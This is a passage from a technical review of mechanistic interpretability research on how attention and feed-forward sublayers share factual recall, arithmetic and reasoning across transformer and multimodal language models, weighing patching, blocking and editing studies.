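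None of this selects the particular fact requested in the prompt. To find out where that happens, they decoded each sublayer's output at the last position and checked whether its top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention output matched the answer for 68.2 percent of the facts, and at least one feed-forward output did for 31.3 percent. When an attention output matched, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not just copying the most prominent word from that vector.

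Attention heads seem to hold part of the knowledge. When attention extracted the answer, a head's weights alone linked the subject to the answer in 30 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J. Most of these heads in GPT-2 XL were in layers 24 to 45. The country-to-capital head that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is therefore probably not an isolated case. The feed-forward sublayer that Merullo and colleagues found changing "Poland" to "Warsaw" would be an example of the less common route.

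These percentages depend on a strict and approximate test. It doesn't count a feed-forward sublayer that decisively raises the score of "Seattle" if another token ranks first in that sublayer's output. Decoding also works less well in early layers, so it may miss information that is not yet represented in terms of the output vocabulary. The blocking experiments don't have this problem, and they independently show that the model still needs attention after the early feed-forward sublayers.

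For factual recall in these two models, feed-forward sublayers therefore usually act before attention. However, an earlier attention step has to join "Space" and "Needle" before a feed-forward sublayer can add anything about Seattle. The two-stage account fits these first two steps well but not the attention step that follows them.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues had a second argument for feed-forward storage. If these sublayers hold facts, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one of them. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward sublayer as a lookup table. The activations at the last token of the subject serve as the key k, and the researchers search for an output vector v that makes the model give the new answer. They then make the smallest suitable change to the matrix:

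```
W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,   so that   W_new k = v
```

Here C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text, and Λ is the correction needed at k. Including C limits the damage to other facts. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer in 99.8 percent of cases on a standard test. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6 percent, but its edits carried over to rephrased questions only 47 percent of the time.

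Successfully editing a fact in a layer is weak evidence that the layer stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, reasoned that an edit in layer 6 should work best for facts that causal tracing places in layer 6. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J and measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. In layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

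This is partly a ceiling effect, because edits achieved more than 96 percent of the possible rise in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this also weakens the storage argument. If edits can insert a new fact in almost any layer, success in layer 6 is no evidence that the old fact was stored there. Such edits could work because a strong new vector in the residual stream can outweigh the old answer, wherever that answer came from.

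The objection means that the edits can't be used as evidence for where facts are stored. It does much less to weaken the evidence for the order of the sublayers, which comes from patching and blocking during ordinary runs. Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to locate information in a forward pass. They also found that the location varies a great deal from fact to fact. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 of GPT-J, well outside the range that looks important on average.

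### Newer models and early attention

The early steps seem to vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts for each model. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on a Qwen model, restoring early attention outputs had a notably large effect.

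Their next test suggested the opposite. They restored the clean vector at the subject but kept one sublayer's output noisy. For each type of sublayer, they chose the layer where the tracing effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed.

| Model | Attention kept noisy | Feed-forward kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
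| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on attention less than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a disabled attention sublayer, so the test underestimates attention's importance. They therefore zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top tokens were still related to the subject. In this test, early attention mattered a lot in the Qwen models, and they conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention.

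The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. If attention can't bring "Space" to the position of "Needle", the feed-forward sublayers will retrieve facts about needles, so early attention would be essential even if it stored no facts. Zeroing five sublayers at once may also give later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

The difference between families has exceptions, too. Zeroing early attention also did the most damage in Llama 3.2 3B, and early attention had a strong effect in the tracing test on GPT-2 Large. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. According to the study, which used a small sample of 100 facts per model, the causes of these differences are unclear.

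These results make the first half of factual recall in Qwen models look somewhat more like the two-stage account, because early attention plays a larger part in it. Choe and colleagues studied the subject's position and did not test how the answer reaches the last position, so their results don't change the account of the second half. The evidence that late attention usually extracts the answer still comes mainly from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

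### Adding two numbers

Arithmetic fits the account better. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", mainly in GPT-J. They patched one sublayer's output at a time from one question into another. With r for the result of the question that supplies the output, r′ for the result of the question that receives it, and P* for probabilities after the patch, they measured:

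```
effect = ½ · [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r)  +  (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]
```

Suppose a researcher patches an output from 25 + 7 into 14 + 9. If the probability of "32" rises from 2 to 6 percent and that of "23" falls from 60 to 30 percent, the effect is ½ · (2 + 1) = 1.5. (These probabilities are invented.)

A large effect could mean that the output carries the numbers 25 and 7, or that it already carries the result. To tell these apart, the researchers also used pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping outputs between these questions should leave the answer unchanged if the outputs carry only "32", but should still disrupt it if they carry the numbers. For example, a patch that replaces only some of the information might leave the model with 25 and 18 and push it towards 43.

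At the last position, the patches had large effects for attention in layers 11 to 18 and for feed-forward sublayers around layer 20. When the two questions had the same result, the effect of the late feed-forward sublayers fell sharply, while attention's effect stayed about the same. Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers, and the feed-forward sublayers seem to add the result. Put together, the reported mechanism handles 25 + 7 in GPT-J like this:

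1. In the first layer, the feed-forward sublayer transforms the vectors for "25", "plus" and "7", each at its own position.
2. In layers 11 to 18, attention carries information about both numbers and the operation to the last position. Layer 13 contributes most.
3. In layers 19 and 20, the feed-forward sublayers at the last position add a vector that favours "32".
4. The residual stream carries this vector through the remaining layers, and the model predicts "32".

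The model's design would allow it to begin the addition before the last position, because the position of "7" can already attend to "25" and "plus". Perhaps it handles facts differently because facts about the Space Needle are useful for many questions and a model can retrieve them as soon as it has the name. Computing a sum before it is clear that one is needed is probably much less useful.

This result is more useful than the one for word pieces in Llama 2 because GPT-J runs the sublayers of each layer in parallel, so the order here is between layers. The team reports the same general pattern for Pythia 2.8B, Llama 7B and a version of Llama trained further on arithmetic. But attention has most of its effect in the middle of GPT-J, between about 40 and 65 percent of depth, rather than early. In Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments, Llemma still needed the numbers at about 90 percent of depth,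 so the timing varies between models or methods.

Stolfo and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on questions with three numbers, which raised its accuracy to about 40 percent. A strong feed-forward effect at the last position appeared only after this training. The researchers measured effects through changes in the probability of the correct result, and a model that can't work out the result has little information about it for any sublayer to carry. The stronger effect therefore doesn't establish that the model improved because its feed-forward sublayers took on the calculation.

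### Do only better models divide the work?

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) make the stronger claim that a clear division of work between the sublayers accompanies skill at arithmetic. They compared GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-2 XL on additions and subtractions in which every number was a single token. On the harder set of additions, with numbers up to 520, GPT-NeoX-20B got 79 percent right and GPT-2 XL got none right.

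The logit lens was applied at the last position twice per layer, once after adding attention's output and again after adding the feed-forward output. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the probability on numbers after attention rose suddenly in some layers, reaching between 87 and 99 percent in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21 of 44. In 49 percent of the sums, the first number being added was the top prediction after attention in at least one layer, and the second number was in 45 percent. Neither was ever the top prediction after the feed-forward output was added. In GPT-2 XL, the predictions after attention and after feed-forward were much alike, and the numbers from the sum appeared in both.

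The correct result emerged much later. For the harder additions, it became prominent around layers 35 to 40, and its prominence jumped again in the final layer. When all the numbers were below 100, it appeared from about layer 26 and was usually the top prediction by layers 32 to 34. Easier sums thus seem to be ready sooner, whereas Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems used deeper layers. The two findings are compatible because the logit lens shows when an answer becomes visible, while their depth score measured which layers affected later positions.

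Baeumel and colleagues also patched attention outputs between sums, and found the logit lens to be a poor guide to when information arrives. The lens clearly showed a "+" after attention in layer 37, in almost 98 percent of the sums. But replacing the attention output of layer 14 with one from a subtraction lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30 percent, so the last position had evidently received the operation more than 20 layers before the "+" became visible. The patches suggest that attention in layers 12 to 19, about 27 to 43 percent of the way through the model, brings in most of the information.

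The evidence about the feed-forward sublayers is weaker. The team patched only attention outputs and acknowledges that further experiments are needed to confirm that the feed-forward sublayers rely on what attention brings in. GPT-NeoX-20B also runs the two sublayers of each layer in parallel, so when adding the feed-forward output removes a number from the top prediction, that sublayer can't have been responding to the number that attention brought in within the same layer.

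The claim about skill is tentative because it rests on one model that is good at arithmetic and one that is bad at it. GPT-NeoX-20B also has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, different training data and a different arrangement of sublayers, and any of these might explain the contrast. Comparing models that have the same design and differ mainly in arithmetic ability would be much more convincing.

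Knowing the order in which the sublayers act would not show what the feed-forward sublayers compute. Baeumel and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nikankin and colleagues that explains arithmetic as a collection of heuristics rather than a single coherent algorithm. They also cite studies that found more structured methods, such as separate pathways for separate digits. With either kind of calculation, attention could first bring in the numbers and the feed-forward sublayers could then produce the result.

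The table sets the traced orders against the two-stage account. Depths are approximate.

| Task | Order found | Depth | Fit with the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining word pieces (12 models) | Attention brings in the earlier pieces, then feed-forward sublayers combine them | Both within the first 6 to 30% of layers | Right order, but no late feed-forward stage |
| Recalling a fact (GPT-2 XL) | Feed-forward sublayers add facts at the subject, then attention usually extracts the answer | Feed-forward strongest near 30%, extracting heads mostly at 50 to 94% | Mostly reversed |
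| Simple arithmetic (GPT-J) | Attention brings the numbers to the last position, then feed-forward sublayers add the result | Attention at 40 to 65%, feed-forward at about 70% | Right order, with attention later than the account suggests |
| Simple arithmetic (GPT-NeoX-20B) | Attention brings the numbers and the operation, and the result appears later | Attention at 27 to 43%, result from about 80% on harder sums | Right order, but weak evidence for the feed-forward part |

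## Is the later stage reasoning, and do feed-forward sublayers carry it?

On most tasks that researchers have called reasoning, attention contributes at least as much as the feed-forward sublayers, and the relevant computation happens mainly in the middle layers. This is evidence against the idea that feed-forward sublayers do the reasoning near the final layer. However, the result depends heavily on how researchers define reasoning, because some definitions almost guarantee that they will attribute it to attention.

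### What the studies count as reasoning

The broadest definition of reasoning comes from Chen, Bruna and Bietti. They call a prediction in-context reasoning if it depends on several tokens that may be far apart, and a distributional association if it depends only on the last token. By this standard, completing "Madrid is located in" with "Spain" is reasoning, because "in" alone would suggest "the". Only attention can bring in other tokens, so reasoning in this sense requires attention. The definition leaves open how much the feed-forward sublayers also contribute.

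Other researchers ask the model to combine facts stated in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of premises such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C", which imply that A is the grandfather of C. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that state two facts, for example that Paris is France's capital and that France belongs to Europe, and then ask which continent Paris is in. In both cases the answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to find it.

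Applying a rule demands more, as in the propositional logic study by Chen, Yan and colleagues, where the model receives the truth values of A and B and has to give the truth value of a formula such as "not A or not B". *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looks for representations of abstract patterns, such as ABBA, that stay the same when the words change.

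Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, measure reasoning by scores on difficult mathematics and science benchmarks. These benchmarks come closest to testing what most people mean by reasoning, but a model's score can also rise because it writes longer answers or has learned the expected format.

### Word pairs against context

Chen, Bruna and Bietti designed an artificial task that requires both of their kinds of prediction at once. The vocabulary consists of 65 characters and an extra symbol, "#". One character, say "q", is the trigger. Within a sequence, either "#" or one particular other character, say "k", always follows the trigger, so "qk" and "q#" might both appear. The sequence ends in "q", and the model has to predict what comes next. Another sequence may use "m" instead of "k", so the model can only find that character by reading the context. It can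 learn to predict "#" from the trigger alone, because "#" is possible in every sequence.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on this task, with "#" following the trigger half the time. The trained model correctly gave "#" a probability of about one half. When they removed the second layer's feed-forward sublayer, the model gave the correct character other than "#" a probability of about 98 percent. Attention in that layer had learned to look at the places where this character followed the trigger and to ignore those where "#" did. The feed-forward sublayer had learned that "#" follows "q", while attention used the context to predict the other character.

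To explain why, the researchers analysed a simpler model with one attention sublayer and one linear feed-forward sublayer, whose trainable weights all start at zero. They calculated how far the first training step moves the score of "#" ahead of all other scores. Let α be the probability of "#", N the number of other characters, T the length of a sequence, m the number of training sequences, and η the learning rate for each sublayer:

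```
               signal        random error, up to constants
feed-forward   η_f · α       η_f · √(log N / m)
attention      η_v · α / N   η_v · [√((1/(TN) + 1/N²) · log N / m) + log N / m]
```

The feed-forward sublayer reads the last position, which always holds the trigger. Attention starts by averaging all positions equally, which mixes the trigger with everything else and makes the signal N times weaker, while the random error shrinks less. The feed-forward sublayer can therefore learn about "#" reliably from few sequences, whereas attention needs a number of sequences roughly proportional to N. A second calculation shows that once the feed-forward sublayer has learned about "#", the next update makes attention give more weight to the positions with the correct character.

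This argument is about how fast each sublayer learns at the very start of training, in a much simplified model. It doesn't show that attention can't store word pairs. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a model without feed-forward sublayers, attention's value matrix stored the association with "#" too.

In Pythia 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, they used a milder intervention. They kept the feed-forward sublayers but replaced some of the weight matrices with low-rank versions, which keep only the directions with the largest singular values. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 49.9 to 2.7 percent and that of "Spain" rose from 7.9 to 30.0 percent. On 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the correct name went from 2.3 to 12.3 times as likely as "the".

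Feed-forward weights thus seem to promote common continuations that compete with the answer from the context. But "the" isn't a mistake here, since the unmodified model continued with "the north of Spain". It also predicted "Spain" directly when the prompt ended in "the country of". The intervention removed a competitor of "Spain", but it doesn't show that attention retrieved "Spain" without any contribution from feed-forward sublayers.

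On the GSM8K mathematics problems, with one worked example in the prompt, simplifying the feed-forward weights raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 percent. With the usual eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy slightly, from 82.7 to 82.3 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.0 to 53.8 percent. These drops suggest that the deleted part of the weights held more than distracting word pairs.

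### Two premises, three layers and no feed-forward sublayers

Guo and colleagues found a task that attention can handle by itself. They trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each prompt mixed together five chains of two premises, such as A→B and B→C, and ended with the first item of one chain. The model had to name the last item of that chain. Skipping every feed-forward sublayer hardly changed the model's accuracy, even at the end of training, when the model was nearly always right.

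The trained model found the answer in three steps:

1. In the first layer, the second item of each premise copies the item before it. The position of B then also holds A, and the position of C also holds B.
2. In the second layer, the final position, which holds A, attends to the position where B is stored together with A, and copies B.
3. In the third layer, the final position uses B to find the position where C is stored together with B, and copies C.

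Attention therefore performs the last step of the deduction, in the top layer. With this method, a chain of k premises needs k + 1 layers. The model learned the method suddenly, after about 800 training steps. Before that, it could identify the five items that ended a chain but guessed among them.

The limitation is that everything the model has to produce is already in the prompt, so it can find C with two correct lookups. A question about the capital of Verdi's native country instead requires the model to supply both facts from its weights.

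Large pretrained models don't necessarily use this method either. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B could solve such problems when the prompt contained one chain, but when Guo and colleagues added a second, unrelated chain, the models guessed between the two. A small amount of fine-tuning corrected this.

### Does one attention matrix do the reasoning?

In an attention sublayer, a final matrix called the output projection combines the values that the heads have collected into the vector that the sublayer adds to the residual stream. Shao and Wu propose that this matrix is the most important component for reasoning, and perhaps the only one that matters. They base this mainly on comparisons between ordinary Qwen 2.5 models and versions that DeepSeek trained further on step-by-step solutions.

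They first measured how much each matrix had changed during this further training. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output projections had changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they had changed the second most. This is weak evidence for much the same reason that output length is, since the size of a change to a matrix may not reflect its effect on the answer.

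They then copied one type of matrix at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into the ordinary one. The ordinary model solved 6.7 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. It solved 20.0 percent with the reasoning model's output projections, close to the reasoning model's own 23.3 percent. It solved none with either the reasoning model's feed-forward sublayers or its query, key and value matrices.

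The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was from two solved problems to six. The gain also disappeared in the 7-billion-parameter models, where the copied matrices made the answers longer but not more accurate. Shao and Wu suspect that the normalisation weights of the larger models had drifted too far apart. Copying the feed-forward sublayers produced a model that wrote gibberish, probably because the rest of the network couldn't work with the new weights, so this failure isn't evidence against feed-forward sublayers carrying out the reasoning.

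For the larger models, they fine-tuned only some of the weights on 1,000 worked solutions. The results for Qwen 2.5 32B, in percent, were:

| Weights trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Embeddings and output matrix | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| These and the output projections | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| These and all other attention weights | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
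| All weights | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Training the output projections matched full training on AIME, but gave only a third of the full gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All the trained versions also adjusted the normalisation weights.

The last two rows differ only in whether the feed-forward sublayers were trained, and training them improved all three scores. The same happened with the 14-billion-parameter model. The comparison doesn't include a model whose feed-forward sublayers were trained without the attention weights, which would have been the natural test of the claim that attention's output projection matters most.

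A more basic problem is that fine-tuning shows where a new behavior can be added, which isn't necessarily where the model does the underlying computation. Hase and colleagues found the same problem with edited facts. A model seems unlikely to learn much mathematics from 1,000 solutions. It may instead learn to write longer answers, and copying the output projections more than doubled the average length of the small model's answers.

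### Where in the stack the reasoning happens

The output projection exists in every layer, so Shao and Wu's results don't show at what depth reasoning happens. Chen, Yan and colleagues provide better evidence on depth, and they examined the attention and feed-forward sublayers separately. They tested Qwen3 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 11 kinds of propositional rule. A typical prompt contains facts ("A is True, B is False"), an expression ("C = (¬A or ¬B)") and a query ("C is"). The model has to answer "True" or "False" immediately, so it can't write out any steps. In harder versions, it must first work out an intermediate value.

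At each layer, the researchers replaced the outputs at the facts, the expression or the query with an average over the prompt. They did this for attention, for the feed-forward sublayers and for both together. In all three cases, replacing the facts did most of its damage in early layers, replacing the expression in middle layers, and replacing the query in late layers. So feed-forward sublayers matter even while the model is processing the facts, and attention still matters when it processes the query, though the balance between them may shift.

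Part of this order is unavoidable because the model predicts its answer from the last token of the query, so only that token can matter in the layers near the top. The order in which the facts and the expression matter is more informative, because it stayed the same when the researchers put the expression first in the prompt.

The models also kept using the facts after the early layers. The researchers changed a fact so that the answer changed, then restored the original vector at that fact's position in late layers. This recovered more of the original answer for rules that were harder for the models (the average correlation was 0.45). Models seem to use the facts again in late layers when a problem is difficult, which doesn't fit the idea that reading ends before reasoning begins.

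Certain attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, attend from the expression or the query back to the words "True" and "False" in the facts. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers replaced the outputs of 64 such heads with averages, and the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one fell by 0.74. Doing the same to 64 heads with no identified role raised it by 0.04. The contrast was much less clear in the other two model families, since Mistral also got worse when random heads were replaced, and Llama lost most of its ability when any eight of the identified heads were replaced.

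The results for Llama and Mistral are less reliable for another reason. The researchers analysed only pairs of prompts for which a model got both versions right. When the facts came first, the Qwen models got both right for about three quarters of the pairs, but Llama and Mistral did so for only 35 to 38 percent. Random guessing would get both right for 25 percent, so the Llama and Mistral samples probably contain many lucky answers.

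Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that abstract rules form in the middle layers. They used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier on one set of words to recognise the pattern from the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other set. The classifiers did best in the middle layers of Qwen3 8B, where the words themselves were harder to recover. Results were broadly similar in two other Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

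Only attention can compare the fourth word with the first, so it must contribute to recognising the pattern. But the classifiers take the sum of both sublayers' outputs as input, so they don't show what each sublayer contributes.

The team recorded the length of each sublayer's output vector at every generated token while the model solved ten GSM8K problems. From pairs of these records, they calculated two scores. The composition score is high when two components together predict the next step in a way that neither does alone. The preservation score is high when both components carry the same information from one step to the next. For the feed-forward sublayers alone, composition gradually became more prominent towards the later middle layers. Including attention produced a clearer peak in roughly the same region.

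The gradual rise in vector length in the feed-forward sublayers slightly resembles what the two-stage account predicts. But length doesn't capture a vector's direction, and ten problems is a very small sample. The evidence from removing attention heads is stronger. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the heads with the highest composition scores relative to their preservation scores lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, while removing the heads with the lowest relative scores lowered it least. Skipping middle layers also changed the contributions of later layers the most.

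*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to two stages. The researchers gave models example descriptions paired with the words they describe, then asked for the word that fits a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3.1 70B got 75 percent right with one example and 88 percent with 24. The main directions of its vectors changed quickly from layer to layer until about layer 36 to 40 of 80, then stayed largely the same.

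Xu and colleagues conclude that attention heads in the early and middle layers build this shared set of directions and that later layers use it to predict the word. This supports the idea that processing changes around the middle of the stack. It gives less support to calling the two stages "reading" and "reasoning", because going from a description to a concept sounds more like reasoning, and much of that seems to happen while attention is still building the representation.

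The study by Fartale and colleagues should carry little weight here, although its title suggests that it addresses this question directly. Its abstract reports that disabling separate circuits for recall and reasoning in Qwen and Llama models lowered performance by up to 15 percent. But the experiments in the body cover only one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 60 questions. They compare activations without establishing cause and effect, and the conclusion describes the ablation results as inconclusive.

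The team classified 15 of the 28 layers as specialised for recall, three (layers 1, 2 and 18) for reasoning, and ten as mixed. It also found that 583 of the 784 attention heads were specialised. Such a high number suggests that the measurements may have picked up differences in wording. A reasoning question about Paris has more than twice as many words as "What is the capital of France?", and length affects one of the measures, the entropy of attention weights. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of 2.1 over 8 tokens and 3.0 over 20, whatever the question requires.

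### What written steps change

Most of the tests above give a model one forward pass to find the answer. A model that writes a chain of thought gets a new pass for every token, so its lower layers can use what its upper layers have already worked out. Suppose a model is adding 4 + 7 + 2 + 5, and its upper layers find that the first three numbers sum to 13. If it writes "13", the first layer receives that number in the next pass, and all the layers can help to add 5. A 32-layer model that writes 200 tokens can run up to 6,400 layers of computation in sequence, although it still has only 32 sets of weights.

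Attention connects these steps. To add 5 to 13, the model has to fetch "13" from the position where it wrote that number and "5" from the question. The model reads each conclusion in the next pass, so reading and reasoning alternate throughout the solution even if the two-stage account is true of each pass.

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how the final answer draws on the written steps in three small models that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its larger model R1. On MATH-500, the models were about 10 percent more accurate when they wrote a reasoning section first than when the researchers filled that section with a dummy statement that the thinking was finished. Both conditions kept the instruction to reason step by step, so the models could still work through the problem in the answer itself, and the comparison probably understates how much written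 steps help.

The heads that attended most strongly from the answer to the reasoning section were mainly in the middle layers:

| Model (layers) | Layers with most of these heads | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B (32) | 8–16 | 25–50% |
| R1-Qwen-7B (28) | 14–22 | 50–79% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B (28) | 12–20 | 43–71% |

As a model wrote its answer, the attention of some of these heads moved through the reasoning section at a matching pace. It often stopped near words like "wait", where the model had begun to check its solution. Few of the heads that did this were among those the researchers identified as copying repeated sequences or retrieving passages from a long text.

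To test whether the answer depends on what these heads could be reading, the researchers used pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They copied the residual stream at the decisive number from one question's reasoning section into the other's. In the example they show in detail, this patch moved the answer up to about halfway towards the other number. The effect faded in the middle layers, at about the depth where patches at the end of the answer started to work. Attention must have carried the number from the reasoning section to the answer in those layers, because nothing else can move it between positions.

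This describes how a model uses a conclusion it has already written down, which is closer to copying than to reasoning. The patches replaced the whole residual stream, so they also can't show which sublayer produced the conclusion. One of the researchers' examples shows how attention might contribute to a mistake. While simplifying an expression, the smallest model wrote "C is 0" and lost the constant term of −24. At that point, a middle-layer head was attending strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0. If that head caused the error, the model went wrong by attending to an irrelevant premise.

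### Could attention select and feed-forward sublayers conclude?

A defender of the two-stage account could reply that much of this evidence concerns finding the premises, whereas reasoning is what the model does with them. On this view, attention fetches the values of A and B, and a feed-forward sublayer works out what follows. The reply has some mathematics on its side. Let a and b be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. "Either A or B, but not both" is then

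```
max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)
```

which a feed-forward sublayer can compute exactly with two neurons. Attention with fixed weights can only produce a weighted sum of a and b, plus a constant. For any such sum, the results for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same total as those for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The sum therefore can't be positive for the first two cases and negative for the other two.

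But attention weights depend on the content, so one head can retrieve the value of A, and a head in a later layer can attend to different positions depending on that value. Many rules don't need this two-step lookup. For "A or B" or "not A or not B", a weighted sum and a threshold are enough. Feed-forward sublayers are therefore mathematically well suited to drawing conclusions, but not necessary for it.

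The best evidence for the reply comes from arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues found that the late feed-forward outputs in GPT-J mostly carried the result of a sum, while attention carried the numbers. GSM8K scores fell only slightly when the feed-forward weights were simplified, and scores were better when fine-tuning included the feed-forward sublayers. Both results also fit the reply, but neither shows what those sublayers compute.

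The results on two-hop problems are evidence against the idea that feed-forward sublayers do the later reasoning, because attention both finds the premises and produces the conclusion in those problems. The late attention heads that extract facts are also evidence against it, especially the head that maps countries to their capitals. In the task with "#", the last feed-forward sublayer interfered with the answer that depended on the context.

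These results would be consistent if the division of labor depended on whether the prompt already contains the answer. When it does, attention can find and copy it, and the feed-forward sublayers mostly add what usually comes next. When the model has to produce something new, such as a sum, the feed-forward sublayers seem to matter more. The country-to-capital head is an exception, so this is at most a tendency.

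Propositional logic would be a good test because the model has to work out the answer, even though the words "True" and "False" are both in the prompt. Chen, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the feed-forward sublayers encode the facts, apply the rule or combine the values at the end. Stolfo and colleagues compared sums with equal results, and a similar comparison would help to find out. "A or B" is true when only A is true and when only B is true. Swapping late feed-forward outputs between prompts for these two cases should not change the answer if the outputs contain only the conclusion, but may change it if they still contain the facts.

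## Do multimodal models show the same division?

Models that take images as well as text show parts of the same division, but how much depends on the model and on what it has to write. Models of the LLaVA family take what they need from an image within roughly the first third of their layers when the answer is a single word. Newer models that write out their reasoning can still need the image more than three quarters of the way through their layers. Attention and feed-forward sublayers also do different work in these models, but they seem to do so throughout the stack, whereas the two-stage account predicts a change with depth.

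### How an image gets into a language model

Most of these models join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder, usually a transformer itself, cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. A small connecting network then turns these vectors into image tokens, which have the same number of entries as word embeddings. The image tokens enter the language model's first layer together with the words of the question. Google's PaliGemma 3B turns a 448-by-448-pixel picture into 1,024 image tokens, so the image usually takes up far more of the prompt than the question does.

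In LLaVA, the image comes before the question, so the representations of the image tokens can't depend on the question. The model has to select the relevant image information at the question or answer positions, which can attend to the image.

Image tokens have also been processed more than word embeddings when they enter the language model. The embedding of "ear" is the same in every sentence, whereas an image token from a dog's ear has been through the encoder's attention and may already hold information about the whole dog. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) compared the image tokens of a fruit bowl before the language model had processed them, and found that the tokens most similar to one from a blueberry came from related parts of the picture. Some of the mixing that the two-stage account assigns to the early layers can therefore happen before the language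 model's first layer.

### Two steps of reading in LLaVA

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked attention between groups of positions in four LLaVA models to find out when information from the image reaches the words. They used six types of question about photographs, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and analysed only the questions a model answered correctly. They blocked one route at a time in nine neighbouring layers and measured the relative fall in the answer's probability. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers.

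| Blocked route | Layers where this hurt | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | 0 to 4 | About 60% on average |
| Image to question | Around 10 | About 21% on four question types, less on the other two |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% |
| Image directly to last position | Almost none | Negligible, except for a slight fall on one question type |

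Information from the image therefore reaches the question in two steps. To find out what information each step transfers, Zhang and colleagues divided the image tokens into those that cover an object named in the question and those that don't. Blocking the tokens outside the objects did most of its damage in the lowest layers, while blocking the object tokens did most of its damage around layer 10. They conclude that the model first adds general information about the whole image to the question, and later adds details about the named objects, such as the bed and the door.

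This interpretation is plausible but not certain. The rest of a picture often contains many more tokens than the named objects, so blocking it removes more information and disturbs the remaining attention weights more. A token from the wall beside the bed may also hold information about the bed, because the encoder's attention can spread it there. The depths are approximate too, since blocking nine layers around layer 10 affects layers 6 to 14. The most important result here is more certain, which is that attention from the question to the image hardly matters after about the first third of the layers.

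The last position gets information about the image indirectly, through the question tokens, in the middle layers. Measured with the logit lens, the probability of the correct answer in lower case ("right") rose around these layers from almost zero to between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the type of question. In higher layers it fell again, while the probability of the capitalized form ("Right") rose. Much of the visible change in the upper half was therefore in capitalization. These questions are easy for the models, but the result fits the suspicion of Csordás and colleagues that the upper half of a model mainly adjusts an existing prediction.

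Both reading steps happen in the layers that the two-stage account assigns to reading, but the blocking experiments can't show what the feed-forward sublayers did during those steps.

### Does language take over around layer 20?

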